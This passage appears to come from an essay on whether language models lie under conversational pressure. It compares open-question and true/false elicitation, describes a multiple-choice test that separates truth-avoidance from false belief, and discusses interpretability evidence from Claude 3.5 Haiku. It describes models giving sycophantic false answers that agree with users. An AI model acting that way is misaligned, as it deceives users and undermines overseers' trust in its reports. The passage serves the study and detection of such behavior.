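Assume that the 40 facts are among the 60, and the 60 among the 90. An auditor will count 50 lies if they use the open question to find out what the model knows, but 20 if they use the true/false check without pressure. The other 30 facts were unavailable in the true/false format before anyone applied pressure.

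Even the 20 may not all be lies. The model may still store the true answers, but pressure in the conversation might make them harder to retrieve. Alternatively, the model may retrieve them and still output an answer that agrees with the user.

This creates a problem for the access view. If "under pressure" counts as a separate elicitation condition, anyone could redescribe a liar as a fragmented agent that loses access to the truth whenever lying would benefit it. We can use Elga and Rayo's tables to predict what an agent will do only if we also know its desires, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* stresses that we are often unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its desires.

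Behavior can still help, because a model has to use the truth to avoid it. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of France and Paris is one of four options. A model that can't access the answer and guesses evenly will pick Paris about a quarter of the time, while a model that is avoiding the truth will almost never pick it. A model that has come to believe the capital is Lyon will also almost never pick Paris. But if the researcher replaces Lyon with another city, that model no longer has a better candidate than Paris, whereas the model that is avoiding the truth will still avoid Paris.

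Looking inside the model during the suspected lie is more direct, but finding the right answer represented there isn't enough to show that the model was dishonest. In most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers to prompts that hinted at harm, its "correct answer" feature still favored the right option, but the attention heads often failed to attend to that option. On the access view, the model answered wrongly because it couldn't use what it represented. Calling the answer a lie would require evidence that the representation of the right option helped produce the wrong answer.
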